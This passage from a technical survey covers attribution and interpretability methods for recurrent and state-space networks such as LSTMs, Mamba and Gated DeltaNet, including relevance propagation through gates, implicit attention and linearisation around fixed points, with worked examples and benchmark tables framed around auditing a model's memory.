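On this task, in the small version of OpenAI's GPT-2, the best circuit used 0.4% of the possible combinations of head and position. It reproduced the full model's behaviour better than at least 80% of random circuits up to about 60% the size of the model. CD-T took seconds, while an older search method often took hours. But circuits that researchers had traced by hand did better than CD-T circuits of the same size.

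An auditor would also need to vary two of CD-T's own conventions. CD-T ignores sign when it ranks heads, so a head that works against the correct answer can rank as high as one that supports it. To keep the calculation stable, it also changes any entry where β and γ have opposite signs, setting one to zero and the other to their sum. If β = 5 and γ = −4.9, β becomes either 0.1 or 0, depending on which one is set to zero.

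A researcher can compare the resulting circuit with circuits from other methods using *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software library that includes CD-T alongside gradient and search methods. A single score for how well a circuit reproduces the model is a weaker check. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compared pairs of equal-sized circuits from four other discovery methods and found that the better-scoring circuit behaved worse on new data in 13% to 24% of pairs, depending on the method.

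## Tracing relevance back through gates, from LSTMs to Mamba

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) traces the score of one output, such as "are", back to the input words. It divides the score among the units of the last layer, then divides each unit's share among the units that fed it, layer by layer, until the whole score is distributed over the input words. LRP scores all words with one forward and one backward pass, whereas contextual decomposition needs a new forward pass for each word. In a gated network, the result depends on how the backward pass divides the score of a product between the gate and the content it scales.

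### The backward pass

A unit's portion of the score is its relevance. The aim is to conserve the total, so that the words' relevances add up to the output score. For a linear layer $z_j = \sum_i z_i w_{ij} + b_j$, Arras and colleagues use the ε-rule,

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_i w_{ij}}{z_j + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_j)}\, R_j ,$$

where $R_j$ is the relevance of output unit $j$ and $\epsilon$ is a small positive number that keeps the fraction finite when $z_j$ is close to zero. Each input receives relevance in proportion to what it added to $z_j$. Suppose two inputs add 3 and −1, the bias adds 1, and the unit's value and relevance are both 3. The inputs then receive 3 and −1. The remaining 1 belongs to the bias and never reaches a word, so the total is conserved only up to the biases and the small amount that $\epsilon$ absorbs.

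At an activation function such as tanh, LRP passes the relevance on unchanged, so the input of a saturated unit receives all of the unit's relevance. At $\tanh(3)$ this is 0.995, compared with 0.03 for gradient times input.

### Four rules for a product

An LSTM multiplies each gate by a signal, which is either the old cell state, the new candidate content or the tanh of the cell. Arras and colleagues compare four rules for dividing the product's relevance between the gate and the signal. The table shows how each rule divides a relevance of 1 when the gate is 0.8 and the signal is −0.5.

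| Rule | Formula for the gate's relevance | Gate | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| All to the signal | $0$ | 0 | 1 |
| Proportional | $\frac{z_g}{z_g+z_s}R_j$ | 2.67 | −1.67 |
| By absolute value | $\frac{\lvert z_g\rvert}{\lvert z_g\rvert+\lvert z_s\rvert}R_j$ | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| Half each | $0.5\,R_j$ | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Each row adds up to 1, so conservation doesn't favour any of the rules. The proportional rule is the hardest to defend because it divides relevance as if the network had added the factors. With a signal of −0.79, it would assign 80 to the gate and −79 to the signal, unless a stabilising term limited the values. Taking absolute values prevents this but still gives the larger factor more credit, for no obvious reason, since doubling either factor doubles the product. An equal split gives each factor its average contribution over the two orders of introducing them, with both starting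 from zero.

When the signal receives all the relevance in an LSTM, the hidden state's relevance goes entirely to the cell. The ε-rule divides it between what the forget gate kept and what the input gate let in. The kept portion goes to the previous cell state. The newly admitted portion goes to the candidate content, where the ε-rule divides it among the current word, the previous hidden state and the bias. In the earlier example, the cell adds 1 at "keys", then keeps 0.9 of it and adds −0.1 at "table", so the rule assigns 0.9 to "keys" and −0.1 to "table". Jumelet and colleagues' generalised contextual decomposition treats gates the same way. On a small addition task, the signal-only scores matched the two added numbers perfectly.

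### Implicit attention

State-space models allow a more direct calculation, because unrolling $h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t$ already gives a sum over the inputs. Reading that sum out with a matrix $C_t$ gives

$$y_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, x_j, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = C_i \left(A_i A_{i-1} \cdots A_{j+1}\right) B_j .$$

The numbers $\alpha_{ij}$ form a matrix with a weight from every input to every later output, like the attention matrix of a transformer. Researchers call this implicit attention. Unlike softmax weights, these can be negative and need not add up to 1. Within one such layer, the products $\alpha_{ij} x_j$ are also what LRP would return if it assigned all relevance to the signal rather than the gates.

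Ali, Zimerman and Wolf first derived these weights for Mamba's recurrence. But a Mamba layer does more. A short convolution first mixes each token with a few earlier ones, a SiLU activation, $\mathrm{SiLU}(u) = u\,\sigma(u)$, follows, and after the recurrence an output gate multiplies the result. Zimerman and colleagues write all of these steps as matrices:

$$y = Hx, \qquad H = W\,\alpha\,Z\,M .$$

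$M$ contains shifted copies of the convolution filter. The diagonal matrix $Z$ holds the factor $\sigma(u)$ from each SiLU, and the diagonal matrix $W$ holds the output gate. Each channel has its own $H$. For Mamba-2, another diagonal matrix on the left represents the normalisation after the gate.

$Hx$ equals the layer's output exactly, except for the biases, which the formula leaves out. But $\alpha$, $Z$ and $W$ hold only for the sentence the network has just read, so $H$ doesn't predict how the layer would mix another sentence.

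Zimerman and colleagues derive such matrices for Mamba, Mamba-2, Griffin and RWKV, and in an appendix for RetNet and HGRN. Griffin has the same parts as Mamba but a different recurrence. In the version of RWKV they analyse, the weights are normalised exponentials and each channel's decay is a learned constant. For simplicity, they leave out a step that mixes each RWKV value with the one before it.

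To score inputs, they used these matrices in methods built for transformers. One method, attention rollout, combines the attention matrices of successive layers. Another also uses gradients, and the table shows its results on ImageNet photographs. The middle columns give the area, in per cent, under the curve of accuracy as they masked between 10% and 90% of the pixels.

| Network and matrix | Most relevant masked first (lower is better) | Least relevant masked first (higher is better) | Pixels correctly assigned to object or background |
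|---|---|---|---|
| Vision Mamba, recurrence only | 16.6 | 39.6 | 74.7% |
| Vision Mamba, full layer | 11.4 | 51.3 | 79.6% |
| Vision transformer | 15.4 | 48.1 | 79.3% |

The two Mamba rows use the same network, so comparing them is fair and shows that the full formulation ranks pixels better. The transformer is a different network and may simply react differently to masked pixels. The last column is weak evidence for an audit because it gives higher scores to maps that outline the object. If a classifier relied on the background, an accurate map would highlight the background and score worse.

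The full formulation also did better than the earlier one with two Mamba language models on a set of science questions, by about 2% on one perturbation measure and at least 10% on another. Leaving the convolution out of the formula lowered the share of correctly assigned pixels from 79.6% to 70.0%. Leaving out the output gate lowered it to 75.1%, and leaving out the SiLU factor hardly changed it.

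### MambaLRP and conservation

In *MambaLRP*, Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues (2024) start from gradient times input, which they treat as a basic form of LRP, and find three places in Mamba where it fails to conserve relevance.

The derivative of a SiLU, $u\,\sigma(u)$, also includes the change in $\sigma(u)$. For $u = 2$, the output is 1.76 but gradient times input is 2.18. Treating $\sigma(u)$ as a constant corrects the score to 1.76.

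In the recurrence, $A_t$, $B_t$ and $C_t$ depend on the input, and each dependence adds a term to the derivative. The method again holds these coefficients constant, which makes the selective layer an ordinary linear layer during the backward pass.

At the output gate, with the first two repairs in place, both factors are linear in the input and their product is quadratic. Gradient times input therefore counts everything twice. For $y = x \cdot 2x$ at $x = 3$, the output is 18 and the score is 36. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues treat half of the product as a constant, which gives each factor half of the relevance. (Arras and colleagues had already objected to an earlier comparison of attribution methods on recurrent networks because it sent ordinary gradients through products.)

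An auditor marks these quantities as constants in the code and computes gradient times input on the modified network, which takes about as much compute as one ordinary gradient. MambaLRP also needs rules for normalisation layers and, in vision models, a convolution rule that gives extra weight to contributions with the same sign as the output. The scores then nearly add up to the output, and biases account for the difference.

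To test the relevance scores, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues removed inputs step by step and plotted the network's score for its predicted class. They measured the area under the curve when the least relevant inputs were removed first, then subtracted the area when the most relevant were removed first. A larger difference means a better ranking.

| Method | Film reviews, Mamba-1.4B | Medical biographies, Mamba-1.4B | ImageNet, Vision Mamba |
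|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | −0.106 | −0.634 | −0.018 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.216 | 1.065 | 1.217 |
| Implicit attention with gradients (recurrence only) | 0.626 | 3.006 | 2.676 |
| LRP without the three repairs | 0.961 | 3.456 | 2.548 |
| MambaLRP | 1.248 | 4.234 | 4.715 |

MambaLRP also came first with the other model sizes and text datasets. The comparison doesn't include the fuller implicit attention of Zimerman and colleagues.

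Rezaei Jafari and colleagues then removed one repair at a time. They also tried a different repair for the output gate, which held the gate constant and so gave all the relevance to the signal.

| Version | Film reviews, Mamba-130M | ImageNet, Vision Mamba |
|---|---|---|
| All three repairs | 1.978 | 4.715 |
| No repair at the SiLU | 1.943 | 4.618 |
| No repair at the output gate | 1.721 | 4.022 |
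| Output gate held constant | 1.577 | 3.592 |
| No repair in the recurrence | 0.577 | 0.144 |

Holding the recurrence's coefficients constant matters far more than anything else. At the output gate, the signal-only rule does worse than no repair, even though it conserves relevance and the unrepaired version doubles it. Conservation is therefore a poor predictor of which rule gives the better ranking.

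Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also used the relevance scores to check whether a correct answer depends on the intended input. They hid a passkey in repeated filler sentences, asked a Mamba model with 2.8 billion parameters to retrieve it, and checked whether the tokens with the highest relevance were where the passkey was. They tested three text lengths, with the passkey at eleven depths. This measure can flag cases for further testing where the model produces the right token from irrelevant text, which retrieval accuracy alone can't reveal.

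### LaTIM and contributions as vectors

*LaTIM* (Pitorro and Treviso, 2025) computes a vector $T_i(x_j)$ for every pair of positions, which is the part of the layer's output at position $i$ that comes from token $j$. It then reduces this vector to a number. One option is to take the vector's length. Another, ALTI, measures how much closer the contribution brings the total to the layer's actual output. Both discard the sign, so they can't distinguish a token that supports an answer from one that opposes it. A third option, ALTI-Logit, compares the contribution with the output vector of a particular word.

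The SiLU in Mamba-1 complicates attribution to individual tokens because it acts on a sum over several neighbouring tokens. If two tokens contribute 1 each, $\mathrm{SiLU}(2)$ is 1.76, but $\mathrm{SiLU}(1) + \mathrm{SiLU}(1)$ is 1.46. Pitorro and Treviso still apply the SiLU to each token's part separately, because this gave a smaller error than the Taylor approximations they tried. For an exact version, they remove the SiLU and retrain the model. They report that the retrained model does its task equally well, but an explanation of it is not evidence about the original. Holding $\sigma(u)$ constant, as implicit attention and MambaLRP do, would give each token 0.88 and an exact sum without retraining, but it relies on another convention.

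The method was tested on models trained to copy a sequence, where each copied token should depend on its source token. The table gives two measures of how well each method ranked the correct source tokens.

| Model and method | Area under the ROC curve | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Mamba-1, implicit attention (recurrence only) | 0.84 | 0.36 |
| Mamba-1, MambaLRP | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| Mamba-1, LaTIM with vector length | 0.88 | 0.41 |
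| Mamba-1, LaTIM with ALTI | 0.86 | 0.47 |
| Mamba-2, implicit attention (recurrence only) | 0.79 | 0.49 |
| Mamba-2, LaTIM with vector length | 0.98 | 0.86 |

A random ranking would score 0.5 in the first column, so MambaLRP did worse than chance here, although it came first in the deletion tests of Rezaei Jafari and colleagues. The tasks are very different. A sentiment classifier gives one answer for a whole text, so a method can do well by finding the few words with strong sentiment, while copying requires the right source for every token. Copying is closer to an audit of memory, so a good deletion score on reviews is not enough reason to trust a method for such an audit.

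### A token that only sets a gate

Implicit attention, MambaLRP and LaTIM all take the recurrence's coefficients as given, although a token can change the state through them alone. Suppose the state is $h = 2$ after the first token. The second token adds nothing to the state but multiplies it by 0.1, where another token would have multiplied it by 0.9. The state is then 0.2 instead of 1.8. This can happen in Mamba because the step size depends on all channels together, so a token whose content is zero in one channel adds nothing there but can still affect how much of the state is kept. If $A = -1$ in that channel, a step size of 2.3 keeps 0.1 of the state and a step size of 0.105 keeps 0.9.

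All three methods assign the whole 0.2 to the first token and nothing to the second. But if the network outputs "plural" whenever the state is above 1, the second token has changed the answer.

Sharing relevance with the gate doesn't solve this. The half-each rule gives 0.1 to the first token's content and 0.1 to the gate, so the second token now appears to support the state that it has nearly erased. LRP divides up only the 0.2 that is left, not the missing 1.6. Scores of 1.8 and −1.6 would also add up to 0.2, but finding them requires knowing that the keep factor would otherwise have been 0.9, because the second token's effect, like dependence itself, is defined only relative to a stated alternative.

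One defence of signal-only rules is the argument Jumelet and colleagues made for their generalised rule, that gates control when content passes while the signal determines what passes. If the question is where the state's content came from, the first token is the right answer in this example too.

The deletion tests of Rezaei Jafari and colleagues provide empirical support for giving gates no relevance. Deleting a token also removes its effect on the gates, so a method that ignores important gate-setting tokens should rank tokens badly. Yet MambaLRP ranked them better than every other method tested, and its ranking became much worse when relevance was allowed into the coefficients. This suggests that few important tokens in these classification tasks act only through the gates. It doesn't show that coefficients should get no relevance, since the alternative was an uncorrected gradient, which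 is noisy and doesn't conserve relevance. The results are also averages over a dataset, so they are weak evidence about a single sentence in which a token does erase the state.

The danger for an audit lies in how it chooses what to test. Swapping the second token would reveal its effect at once, because a swap changes content and gates together. But an auditor who swaps only the words with high scores will never try it. The audit needs a separate gate test in three situations:

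- The verdict says that the state does *not* depend on some input. A score of zero from a signal-only method can't support this.
- An unintended input could work by erasing. Full stops, paragraph breaks and separators are obvious candidates.
- The task itself requires forgetting. If only the entries after a "reset" marker should count, the marker is part of the intended input, and it may write nothing.

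In the gate test, the auditor runs the network on the original sentence and on a version with an alternative token, and stores the coefficients and the written content from both. The auditor then runs it with the original content and the alternative's keep factor. In the example, this changes the state from 0.2 to 1.8, so the whole effect comes from the gate. A run with the original keep factor and the alternative's content measures the effect of the content. If the two effects don't add up to the effect of the full swap, the remainder is an interaction between the gate and the content.

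### MambaLIFT and relevance for the coefficients

Kakati and Puhan (2026), in *MambaLIFT*, a preprint that has not yet gone through peer review, build the alternative into the attribution. Their method explains VMamba, an image classifier that reads a picture as a sequence in four directions. It runs the network on the picture and on a reference image, and divides the difference between the two scores. For a product $y = ab$ that was $a^0 b^0$ in the reference run, the factor $a$ receives

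$$R_a = b^0\,\Delta a + \tfrac12\,\Delta a\,\Delta b ,$$

where $\Delta$ is the change from the reference, and $b$ receives the mirror image. The term that writes to the state is a product of three factors (step size, input matrix and content), and there each factor gets a third of the three-way interaction.

If only the second token differs in the reference run, the keep factor goes from 0.9 to 0.1 while the state before it stays at 2. This rule then gives the gate $2 \times (-0.8) = -1.6$, the same as a swap. If the reference also blanks the first token, the gate gets −0.8 and the content 1.0. Both results are correct, but they divide different totals, −1.6 in the first case and 0.2 in the second.

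Kakati and Puhan repeated the deletion test on 1,000 test images with two sizes of VMamba. When they replaced pixels with the mean colour, MambaLIFT scored 4.16 and MambaLRP 3.88 on the smaller model, and 3.81 and 3.72 on the larger one. When they blurred the pixels instead, the two methods scored nearly the same. On the smaller model, MambaLIFT took about 3 to 9 seconds per image with four reference images of random noise, while MambaLRP took 0.06 seconds.

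Relevance for the coefficients may not have produced even this small advantage. In the calibration runs, MambaLIFT's score rose from 2.79 to 4.10 when Kakati and Puhan turned on a convolution rule that MambaLRP also uses. With a mean-coloured reference instead of noise, MambaLIFT's best score was 3.83, slightly below MambaLRP's 3.85.

Their checks of the method itself are more useful to an auditor. They divided the three-way product in several other ways, all of which conserved the total. Changing the factors one after another produced maps that had a rank correlation of only 0.83 to 0.85 with the original. Changing the reference had a far larger effect, as maps made with a black reference and a mean-coloured one correlated at just 0.11. They also planted four errors in their own code, and one, a wrong derivative, did not break conservation.

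Kakati and Puhan then ran a version of the gate test. They reset the step size and the input and output matrices to their reference-run values, one block at a time, and measured how the class score changed. With noise references, the rank correlation between relevance and effect was −0.09 for these coefficients and 0.29 for the content that the layer writes. Relevance and effect agreed closely for small changes, so the mismatch comes from large changes in a network whose parts all interact.

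The clearest contradiction involved memory. MambaLIFT attributed 30% of the score difference to information carried from one step to the next, but preventing differences in that information from being carried forward raised the predicted class's score by an average of 29% of the same score difference. Giving gates their own relevance therefore makes their role visible, but it can't replace the gate test.

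### Gated DeltaNet

In Mamba, $A_t$ is diagonal, so each entry of the state decays on its own. This isn't true of Gated DeltaNet, the recurrent layer in Qwen3.5. Its state is a matrix $S_t$ that stores values under keys. As *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) describes the update, the layer first shrinks the old memory by a factor $\alpha_t$, then looks up what the memory holds under the current key $k_t$, and corrects it towards the new value $v_t$ with strength $\beta_t$:

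$$S_t = \alpha_t S_{t-1} + \beta_t\big(v_t - \alpha_t S_{t-1}k_t\big)k_t^{\top} = S_{t-1}\,\alpha_t\big(I - \beta_t k_t k_t^{\top}\big) + \beta_t v_t k_t^{\top} .$$

The matrix that multiplies the old state on the right-hand side is not diagonal, because $k_t k_t^{\top}$ mixes the entries. *FG²-GDN* (2026) calls this a rank-1 transition, after the rank of that term. The update is still linear in the old state, so we can unroll it. If the layer reads its memory with a query $q_t$, the weight of the value from position $i$ is

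$$\beta_i\, k_i^{\top}\left[\prod_{m=i+1}^{t}\alpha_m\big(I - \beta_m k_m k_m^{\top}\big)\right] q_t ,$$

with the factors in reading order. Implicit attention therefore exists for this layer too, but a token's key now determines which earlier content it erases.

The two forms of the update also lead to different scores. Suppose one token stores 2 in memory under a key of length 1, and the next token has the same key, a value of 0 and $\alpha_t = \beta_t = 1$. The memory under that key becomes 0. In the left-hand form, the second token writes a correction of −2, so the two tokens score 2 and −2. In the right-hand form, the second token writes 0 and the transition erases the stored 2, so both tokens score 0. The two forms are equivalent and both pairs of scores add up to the true state, but only the scores from the left-hand form show the erasure.

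*DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) carries attribution through this layer, including its retention gate $\alpha_t$ and write gate $\beta_t$. The method compares a fixed response's log-probability given the original prompt with its log-probability in a reference run, where an end-of-sequence token replaces each chosen prompt token. It then divides the difference among the chosen tokens. At each operation, it replaces the derivative with the slope of the line between the values in the two runs, so saturation doesn't hide an input's effect. At products, it splits the interaction equally, as MambaLIFT does. Inside Gated DeltaNet, the original and reference runs lead to two different decompositions, which the method averages.

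Because the total is a measured difference, a token that erases memory can receive a negative score. The choice of reference also matters here, since an end-of-sequence token is unusual in the middle of a prompt and may itself affect the gates. With a fixed response, the scores may understate how much the model would depend on the prompt when writing freely, because once the response states a fact, the model can predict later mentions of it from the response without using the prompt.

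Liang and colleagues tested DeltaTrace on 13 retrieval and reasoning tasks, mainly against FlashTrace, another 2026 method for responses of many tokens. On Qwen3.5-9B, DeltaTrace did better on 9 tasks by one deletion measure and on 12 by another. On Qwen3-8B, which has only attention layers, it did better on 10 tasks by the first measure and worse on the three that asked for the values of several keys. The methods differ in more than how they treat gates, so these results don't isolate the benefit of sending relevance into the gates. The results don't extend to RWKV-7, whose transition matrix is also not diagonal. The RWKV formula from Zimerman and colleagues doesn't fit RWKV-7 because the formula assumes a constant decay for each channel.

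## Approximating the hidden state with linear models, and where this fails

Mamba's state can be unrolled into a sum over the inputs because each update is linear in the previous state. An LSTM's update is not linear, but an auditor can replace it with a linear approximation and unroll that. The resulting sum gives the contribution of an earlier word, such as "keys", to the state several words later. However, this is the word's contribution in the approximation, and the network itself may behave differently.

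### Linearising around a fixed point

To linearise an update $F$, the auditor chooses an expansion point, which consists of a state $h^*$ and an input $x^*$, and keeps only the first-order terms:

$$h_t \approx F(h^*, x^*) + J^{\text{rec}}\,(h_{t-1} - h^*) + J^{\text{inp}}\,(x_t - x^*).$$

The recurrent Jacobian $J^{\text{rec}}$ contains the derivatives of the new state with respect to the previous state, and the input Jacobian $J^{\text{inp}}$ contains the derivatives of the new state with respect to the current input. Both depend on the expansion point.

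A convenient choice is a fixed point, a state that the network leaves unchanged when the input is zero, so that $F(h^*, 0) = h^*$. If we write $\Delta h_t$ for $h_t - h^*$ and start from the fixed point, the approximation unrolls to

$$\Delta h_T \approx \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left(J^{\text{rec}}\right)^{T-t} J^{\text{inp}}\, x_t .$$

Each word has its own separate term, so replacing "keys" with "key" $k$ steps before the end changes the approximate state by $(J^{\text{rec}})^k J^{\text{inp}}(x_{\text{key}} - x_{\text{keys}})$, whatever the other words are.

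The eigenvectors of $J^{\text{rec}}$ show how long the effect lasts. They divide it into modes, each of which grows or shrinks by a fixed factor $\lambda_a$ at every step:

$$\left(J^{\text{rec}}\right)^k J^{\text{inp}} x = \sum_a \lambda_a^k \; r_a \left(\ell_a^{\top} J^{\text{inp}} x\right).$$

The left eigenvector $\ell_a$ determines how strongly the word enters mode $a$. The right eigenvector $r_a$ is the direction along which the state stores it. The time constant $\tau_a = |1/\ln|\lambda_a||$ is the number of steps a decaying mode takes to fall to 37% of its initial size.

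### A line attractor in sentiment networks

Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues applied this analysis to networks that classify reviews as positive or negative (*Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, 2019). Their main example is an LSTM trained on Yelp reviews. To find its fixed points, they started from states the network visits on real reviews and adjusted each one to minimise the squared distance between $h$ and $F(h, 0)$. This gave about 500 approximate fixed points along a curve.

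Such a curve is called a line attractor. Without input, the state moves quickly to the nearest point on the line and then stays almost still, so its position along the line can store a number. At each fixed point, one eigenvalue was close to 1. The slowest mode had a time constant of about 1,000 words, and the next two had time constants of about 100. Over an average Yelp review of about 175 words, the slowest mode keeps 84% of a signal and the next two keep about 17%.

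Positive words such as "amazing" pushed the slowest mode in one direction, negative words such as "horrible" pushed it in the other, and neutral words hardly affected it. The mode's right eigenvector pointed along the line, which was aligned with the output weights. The LSTM therefore mostly kept a running count of positive and negative words. Maheswaranathan and colleagues found the same mechanism in nearly all the networks they trained, which covered four architectures and three sets of reviews.

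For an audit, this result is much more specific than a list of word scores, because it identifies what the state stores, in which direction, and for how long. It also implies that word order should not matter, because the terms of the sum are independent. A bag-of-words model, which gives each word a fixed weight and ignores order, was 93.4% accurate on Yelp, compared with 95.1% for the LSTM. On IMDB film reviews, it did better than the LSTM, at 88.5% versus 86.9%. Counting words is evidently enough for most reviews, but on Yelp the LSTM may be using something that the line attractor doesn't explain.

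### Why small errors build up

Maheswaranathan and colleagues tested the approximation one step at a time. At each word they took the LSTM's true state, applied the linear model at the nearest fixed point and compared the result with the LSTM's next state:

$$\text{one-step error} = \frac{\left\| h_{t+1} - h_{t+1}^{\text{lin}} \right\|}{\left\| h_{t+1} \right\|}.$$

The error was around 10%, which is hard to interpret without a baseline. A state that stores a running count may change little from word to word, in which case a model that repeats the previous state would also have a small error.

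When the linear model ran for many steps without correction, its states diverged from the LSTM's and it classified reviews much less accurately. A linear model trained directly on the reviews was only around 3% worse than the LSTM, so the drop in accuracy was not because linear models are too weak for the task.

We can see why the errors build up by writing $e_t$ for the difference between the true state and the linear model's state. If $r_t$ is the new error made at step $t$, then

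$$e_t = J^{\text{rec}} e_{t-1} + r_t .$$

The linear model carries its own errors forward along with information about words. Suppose each step adds an error of 0.01 in the same direction. In a mode with $\lambda = 0.5$, the total never exceeds 0.02. In a mode with $\lambda = 0.999$, it reaches 1.6 after 175 steps. Errors therefore last longest in the direction that stores the sentiment. They also move the state to places where a different expansion point would be nearer, which increases the next error.

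The Hartman–Grobman theorem guarantees that a nonlinear system behaves qualitatively like its linearisation near a fixed point, but only if no eigenvalue of the linearisation has magnitude exactly 1. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a perfect line attractor, which has such an eigenvalue. Smith, Linderman and Sussillo (2021) point out this gap in *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems*, but add that it has not seemed to cause major problems in practice.

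### Words that change how the network reads other words

A sum with one term per word can't represent "not bad", because the effect of "bad" depends on the word before it. In *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo (2020) began by confirming that their best Yelp network used word order. The network was a gated recurrent unit (GRU), which has gates like an LSTM but no separate cell state. Shuffling the words of each review lowered its accuracy by about 4%, to near that of a bag-of-words model.

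They then built an artificial language to isolate the effect. Its ordinary words had values from −2 ("awful") to 2 ("awesome"). "Extremely" doubled the value of the next word, and "not" reversed the sign of the next four. They trained a GRU to keep a running total, and it again developed a line attractor. Ordinary words moved the state along the line, but modifiers pushed it off the line to a region where the same word had a different effect. The state returned to the line one step after "extremely" and four steps after "not".

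The input Jacobian on the line is therefore wrong for a word that follows "not". It predicts that "good" will add 1, when the network subtracts 1. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo instead take the state right after the modifier, $h^{\text{mod}}$, as the expansion point and linearise only in the input:

$$h_t \approx F(h^{\text{mod}}, 0) + J^{\text{inp}}\big|_{(h^{\text{mod}},\,0)}\; x_t .$$

In the artificial language, the formula's predicted effect on the output averaged about 92% of the true effect. This average uses absolute ratios, so overestimates can offset underestimates, and sign errors would not show up.

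In real reviews nobody knows in advance which words act as modifiers. To find them, the researchers measured how much each of the 10,000 most common words changed the input Jacobian:

$$\Delta J^{\text{inp}} = J^{\text{inp}}\big|_{(h^{\text{mod}},\,0)} - J^{\text{inp}}\big|_{(h^*,\,0)}, \qquad h^{\text{mod}} = F(h^*, x^{\text{mod}}).$$

The words with large changes included "not", "never", "very" and "definitely". They also included "zero" and "five", which make sense as modifiers in "zero stars" and "five stars", and less obvious words such as "poisoning".

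This search helps an audit by finding words that change how the model processes later words, which a score for written content can miss. It might not find words that erase earlier content. To find those, an auditor could apply the same subtraction to the recurrent Jacobian.

The states that followed modifier words differed from the line mainly in two directions, which accounted for 96.2% of their variance. Deviations in these directions faded with average time constants of 2.6 and 4.3 words. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo then removed the part of the state in these two directions at every step. The network still added up sentiment words but no longer responded properly to "not" and "extremely", and its accuracy fell about as much as when they shuffled the words. Removing random directions had a negligible effect. This is strong evidence that the network uses these directions, because the experiment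 changed the network's state and does not rely on the linear model being accurate.

A good average fit can also mislead. In the 2019 study, two or three directions explained about 90% of the variance of the LSTM's states. In the GRU, the two directions with the most variance did not contain the effects of modifiers. An auditor who kept only those two would have wrongly concluded that the network ignores negation.

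The researchers also added modifiers to a bag-of-words model. Each of 400 modifier words changed the weights of the words after it, and this effect faded over time. The first and last words of a review also had adjustable weights. Accuracy on Yelp rose from 93.57% to 95.63%, close to the GRU's 95.84%. Because the new model was trained on the reviews, its accuracy shows that such effects are enough for the task, but not that the GRU produces its answers in the same way.

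Two further findings led to the special treatment of first and last words. The GRU's initial state lies off the line and acts much like "extremely", so words at the start of a review count for more. Each sentiment word also has a temporary effect on the output that fades over about 50 words, so words at the end count for more too. Removing the emphasis at the start reduced the number of correctly classified test reviews by 68, and adding 50 blank tokens at the end reduced it by 20. These losses are small, but they show that a word's weight can depend on its position, which a model that keeps only the slowest mode does not capture.

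### Switching between linear systems

If the right expansion point depends on the context, a linear model can change its expansion point at every step. The standard method has no reliable way to choose the next one without looking at the network's true state. Smith and colleagues therefore train a second small network $E$ to choose it from the linear model's own state $a_{t-1}$:

$$e_t = E(a_{t-1}), \qquad a_t = e_t + J^{\text{rec}}\big|_{e_t}(a_{t-1} - e_t) + J^{\text{inp}}\big|_{e_t}(x_t - x^*).$$

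The linear model uses the recurrent network's Jacobians, so it has no weights of its own apart from $E$. Training updates both networks together and has four aims: the recurrent network should do the task, the linear model should do it too, the expansion points should be close to fixed points, and the two models' states should agree.

Smith and colleagues compared this with the standard method on two artificial tasks with sequences of 25 steps. In one, a GRU had to remember the latest value, −1 or +1, on each of three channels. In the other, a plain recurrent network received two noisy streams of numbers and a signal specifying which to add up. The table gives the average error relative to the size of the network's state, over ten training runs.

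| Task | Standard linearisation, one step at a time | Jointly trained linear model, whole sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Remember three channels | 0.290 | 0.036 |
| Add up the specified stream | 0.385 | 0.009 |

The jointly trained model did much better even though its test was harder. The standard method started each step from the true state, while the jointly trained model ran through the whole sequence on its own.

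A drawback of the joint training is that it also changes the network being explained. On the memory task, an ordinary GRU had stable fixed points for its stored values and unstable ones between them. The jointly trained GRU had eight fixed points, one for each combination of stored values, and each had some modes that neither grew nor faded. When Smith and colleagues started the joint training from the weights of an ordinary trained GRU, the network also moved to this solution. On the other task, joint training did not change the solution much.

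The method is therefore better suited to building a network that is easy to audit than to auditing one already in use. An auditor could leave the network unchanged by freezing the original weights and training only $E$, but training could then no longer make the network easier to linearise, so the errors might be much larger.

In the task with two streams, a good linear model can explain how the network ignores an input, whereas a word score could only give a low number. The network should total the specified stream, which is the intended input, and ignore the other. In the jointly trained model, the left eigenvector of the slowest mode responded strongly to the specified stream and was nearly at right angles to the other one. The eigenvector changed when the signal specifying the stream changed. The strength of the unspecified stream also had no effect on the direction of the network's choice.

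### Implicit n-grams

Sun and Lu (2022), in *Implicit N-grams Induced by Recurrence*, keep the current word exactly as it is and linearise only in the previous state, around $h = 0$:

$$h_t \approx g(x_t) + A(x_t)\,h_{t-1}, \qquad g(x_t) = F(0, x_t), \qquad A(x_t) = \frac{\partial F}{\partial h}\bigg|_{(0,\,x_t)} .$$

The vector $g(x_t)$ is the state the network would reach if it read only this word, and the matrix $A(x_t)$ describes what the word does to the state before it. Unrolling gives

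$$h_t \approx \sum_{i=1}^{t} A(x_t)\,A(x_{t-1}) \cdots A(x_{i+1})\, g(x_i) .$$

This formula has the same form as Mamba's unrolled state. Each term depends on all the words from position $i$ to position $t$, so Sun and Lu interpret the term as representing an n-gram, a sequence of $n$ consecutive words. After "not bad", the approximate state is $g(\text{bad}) + A(\text{bad})\,g(\text{not})$. The second term can differ for every pair of words, so the formula can represent negation without a new expansion point.

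The formula assumes that the previous state is small. In a network with one unit, $h_t = \tanh(x_t + h_{t-1})$, an input of 1 gives $g = 0.762$ and $A = 0.420$. If the previous state is 0.1, the formula gives 0.804 and the true value is 0.800. If the previous state is 1, the formula gives 1.182, which is outside the range of tanh, and the true value is 0.964. If the previous state is −1, the formula gives 0.342 and the true value is 0.

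A network that remembers a lot needs clearly distinct states, so they can't all be close to zero. The assumption of near-zero states is therefore least safe for the networks whose memory an auditor most wants to examine. Sun and Lu measured the one-step error on film-review sentences for three architectures, including the Elman network, which has no gates. They trained each with two strengths of weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small.

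| Network | Weak weight decay | Strong weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Elman | 26.2% | 17.1% |
| GRU | 21.7% | 15.1% |
| LSTM | 46.6% | 33.3% |

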